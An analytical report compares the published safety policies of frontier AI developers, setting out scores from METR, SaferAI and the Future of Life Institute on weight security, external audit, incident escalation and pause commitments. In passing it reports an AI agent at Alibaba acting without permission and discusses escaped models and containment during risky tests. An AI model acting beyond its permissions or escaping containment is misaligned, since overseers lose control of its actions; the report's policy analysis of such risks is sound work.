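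| Microsoft | No promise of an outside check on safeguards | Seoul pledge to share "as appropriate": discretionary | Unspecified safeguards for riskier models: conditional | Stop most criminals and insiders, for high-risk models: conditional | Little or no detail |
| Amazon | No promise of an outside check on safeguards | Share information about threats: firm | "Appropriate" safeguards past a threshold: conditional | Detailed controls, no target level: firm | Unclear |

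The seven companies most often make firm promises about protecting model weights, which they do themselves, and rarely about measures that would give outsiders information or influence. None appears to promise unconditionally that outsiders will examine its models or that it will tell a government when a model becomes dangerous.

Some entries for Meta and xAI may be out of date because both companies had updated their policies by July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). xAI is now called SpaceXAI, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*.

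### Who has compared the policies

In December 2025, METR compared twelve policies by checking each for nine elements, without scoring them. Eleven included measures to protect model weights, and the exception was the policy of Naver, a South Korean internet company. All twelve included some form of accountability, but METR counted even an intention to explore oversight. The nine elements do not include incident response or notice to governments. METR has since updated its list of policies but does not seem to have published a newer comparison.

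Stelling and her colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management, scored the same twelve policies from 0 to 100% on 65 weighted criteria. They based the criteria on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Two researchers did the initial scoring and two more checked it for consistency. A clause with "may" scored lower than one with "will". The median score was 18%. A policy that combined the best existing clause on every criterion would score 54%, so most companies could improve a great deal by copying one another.

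The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, grades companies' practices as well as their written policies. For its July 2026 index, staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, covering 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then gave grades from A to F. Each expert decided how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

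Researchers at UC Berkeley assessed Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta in April 2026 against recommended practices for managing the risks of general-purpose AI. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), they found the companies followed these practices to varying degrees. The researchers called for better documentation and controls, including for models already in use.

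| Company | Written policy, Stelling and colleagues | Safety framework, Future of Life Institute | Overall grade, Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C |
| Microsoft | 18% | Not graded | Not graded |
| Amazon | 18% | Not graded | Not graded |
| xAI | 16% | D | F |

### Scores on the five safeguards

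An overall score can hide large differences between safeguards. Stelling and colleagues also published scores on individual criteria, several of which match the safeguards closely:

| Criterion | Highest score | Other scores |
|---|---|---|
| External audit | G42, 90% | Anthropic 75%; OpenAI 50%; Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI 10% |
| Letting outsiders publish findings without interference | None | All twelve companies 0% |
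| Sharing information with governments and other developers | Anthropic and G42, 90% | Amazon 75%; Google 50%; OpenAI 10% |
| Safeguards against misuse | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, 40% | All others 10–30% |
| Stated security target | G42, 90% | Google and Meta 75%; OpenAI 10% |
| Security measures | Amazon, 74% | Microsoft 49%; Anthropic and OpenAI 40%; Meta 10%; xAI 0% |
| Procedures for escalating incidents | NVIDIA, 75% | Anthropic, G42 and xAI 50%; Google, Meta and Microsoft 10% or less |

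Meta and OpenAI compare differently on the two rows about security. Meta explains fairly well what its security should achieve but gives few details of how, while OpenAI gives more detail about its measures but explains less well what they should achieve.

The Future of Life Institute's experts gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google a C+ for risk assessment, which includes outside testing, with OpenAI slightly ahead. Meta got a D+ and xAI a D-. The experts thought almost no company had a truly independent review of its safety tests, partly because OpenAI and Google offer to pay their testers. Only OpenAI disclosed how outside testing related to internal use, and it said the testing had finished only after a period of broad use by staff.

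The institute did not grade how well companies protect model weights, because they rarely disclose enough about it. The incidents its reviewers discussed mostly involved harm to users, such as suicides that led to lawsuits. The grades therefore provide little evidence of how a company would handle stolen weights or an escaped model. The institute also stopped collecting evidence a month before the Hugging Face break-in, so OpenAI's grade does not account for that failure or the controls the company added afterwards.

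The reviewers also said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had all weakened or dropped their commitments to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement.

### Why the scores disagree

#### Promises and practice

Google and Meta score about the same for their written policies, but Google does much better when reviewers also consider what the companies do. AI Lab Watch, a project that tracked companies' wider safety work until September 2025, gave Google 20% and Meta 5%.

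The one-point gap between Google and Meta in Stelling's ranking is too small to mean much. The overall score averages four parts, and the two companies have the same combined score on three of them. Meta is ahead only because it scored 15% on governance and Google scored 12%. Google had lost marks when it replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". The paper's figures are inconsistent by more than this gap. For example, it gives G42's governance score as 38% in one place and 42% in another.

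Scoring only the text also leaves out what companies do voluntarily and whether they keep their promises. Google and Meta both took part in METR's early 2026 assessment of internal models, although nothing in their policies seems to have required it. xAI released its Grok 4 model without the model card its policy had promised, but this would not lower its score for the written promise.

Grading companies on their practices has a different weakness, because reviewers can judge only what they can see. The five companies that answered the Future of Life Institute's survey took the top five places. xAI, which had answered in earlier editions but not in this one, fell from fourth to seventh. More careful companies may be more willing to answer, but their answers also gave reviewers more to credit. Completing the survey is one of the 37 indicators, as is endorsing a 2025 statement against building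 superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. A company could reasonably decline to do either and still protect its models well.

#### Secrecy about security

A developer may have good reason not to describe its defences in detail, since the description could help an attacker. The three comparisons treat missing details differently. METR gives credit for any commitment to protect weights, the Future of Life Institute leaves the subject out, and Stelling and colleagues mark a company down for the omission.

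Amazon scored 74% partly because it devotes nearly three pages to security measures, including the encryption standards it uses. This detail makes its promises easier to check, but even excellent encryption doesn't stop an insider with legitimate access. xAI's 0% reflects how little its policy discloses about its defences, which might be good or bad. Only tests like the attempted thefts in RAND's benchmarks could show how well either company's defences work, and none of the comparisons included any.

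#### Outdated versions

Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, and METR lists five newer versions. Anthropic's 90% score for sharing information depended heavily on a promise, missing from the current version, to notify the US government about more dangerous models. Its 50% score for commitments to halt development depended on a promise to pause, which it dropped in February 2026. Its newer rules on external review might raise other scores, so it is hard to say where Anthropic would rank today. SaferAI updated its online ratings in July 2026, but the study's scores are for version 2.2.

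Revisions have changed other companies' scores too. xAI's February 2025 policy committed the company to outside testing of its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in some cases. The August version dropped the commitment to outside testing and said only that xAI "may notify" law enforcement. xAI lost marks for both changes.

Despite these differences, Anthropic and OpenAI are at the top of both rankings, and both sets of reviewers criticise the lack of independent oversight. These findings are more reliable than the exact order of the other companies.

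### Developers with narrower policies

Five developers outside the core group have also published policies: G42, from the United Arab Emirates; Naver; the Canadian company Cohere; the chipmaker NVIDIA; and Magic, which builds models for programming. All five policies seem to be unchanged. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list from late 2025, records no updates to them, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still cites Naver's 2024 policy and the 2025 policies of Cohere and G42.

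G42's policy covers only biological weapons and hacking, but its rules on oversight are among the most detailed. G42 promises yearly external audits of whether it has followed the policy, and internal reports on its models' abilities at least every six months. It will also give the UAE government more detailed information than it publishes. G42 came third in Stelling's ranking, with 24%, but SaferAI disclosed that it had helped write the policy, so this high ranking deserves some caution.

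NVIDIA, with 16%, promises regular safety drills to test its emergency plans. It rates each hazard by multiplying its likelihood, severity and observability. But METR found no capability thresholds in NVIDIA's, Naver's or Cohere's policies, so those policies don't specify when a more capable model needs stronger safeguards.

Naver scored 10%. It gives its board or risk management committee the final decision on risks and promises to test its models every three months or whenever their performance increases sixfold. Magic scored 11%. It promises to develop detailed tests for dangerous abilities before it releases frontier programming models.

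Cohere came last, with 8%. Its policy focuses on harms such as malware, child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination. It excludes nuclear weapons and models that copy themselves because Cohere considers the research on these risks too immature. Excluding them may be reasonable while Cohere's models are well behind the leaders, but the company would need to reconsider if it caught up.

Smaller developers sometimes write better clauses than the leading companies. On 24 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the leading companies could learn from these examples, but also that companies with less capable models may find it easier to make ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

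### Developers without a policy

Twenty companies signed the Seoul commitments, and twelve of them have published a safety policy. In late 2025, METR listed six that had not: 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI from China, Inflection AI from the US, Mistral from France, and the Technology Innovation Institute from the UAE. The other two signatories had published other documents instead. IBM's summarised its existing AI governance, and Samsung's was a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

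The leading Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute found that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) had not published a policy. Mistral came last in the index, although it is based in the EU, which has the strictest AI law of the three regions compared here. The AI Act can require a developer to give the AI Office information that the public never sees, so Mistral may have more safeguards than reviewers could find.

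Chinese developers also work under government rules. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) noted that China requires companies to report incidents and label AI-generated content, and has voluntary standards for managing AI risks. On some indicators, this makes Chinese companies more accountable than Western ones. The institute's 2026 reviewers credited Z.ai with some arrangements for responding to incidents and reducing risks from internal use. They also thought Alibaba had properly handled a case in which an AI agent acted without permission.

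But reviewers attributed much of these companies' credit to Chinese regulation rather than their own initiative. One called it "complete passivity" to leave extreme risks entirely to the government. Without published thresholds, outsiders also cannot tell what ability would lead a company such as DeepSeek to restrict a model or delay its release.

### When only some developers have a safeguard

The effect of one company's safeguards depends on what they are meant to prevent. Access controls are weakest when companies adopt them unevenly, because an attacker can choose the least careful developer. Suppose ten companies have models that are equally good at helping people make biological weapons, and nine of them vet their users. An attacker who knows about the tenth loses very little by using its model. The nine would still stop people who act on impulse or don't look further. If their models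 were instead a year ahead of the tenth company's, the attacker would have to accept worse help or wait for that company to catch up.

Protection of weights has a similar limit, because it achieves less once others publish models with the same abilities.

Safeguards against accidents do not depend on rivals in this way. If all ten companies ran equally risky tests and nine of them reliably contained their models during those tests, there would be about 90% fewer escapes. Better containment at OpenAI would have benefited Hugging Face regardless of what DeepSeek or xAI did.

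Telling governments about a new ability can help even if only one leading developer does it, because officials also learn what other developers' models may soon be able to do. The cryptography disclosures led to advice for every organisation that uses encryption, including those that had never used a model from Anthropic or OpenAI.

Safeguards can also spread by example. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says that OpenAI and Google adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy, and that some developers have since added similar filters for biological weapons. Anthropic has an interest in claiming this influence, but GovAI also considers such frameworks a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU.

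Lower standards can spread too, particularly when a company measures the risk of its models against models others have released. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* argues that this practice needs closer scrutiny. Under the Meta policy that Stelling and colleagues scored, a model reached the critical threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If a rival released an equally dangerous model first, Meta's model would no longer be unique, and the commitment to stop development might not apply.

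The Frontier Model Forum argues that fixed thresholds could disadvantage careful companies if their competitors ignored the thresholds. Common rules would reduce that disadvantage, but they would have to cover the developers that have not published a policy, including those in China.
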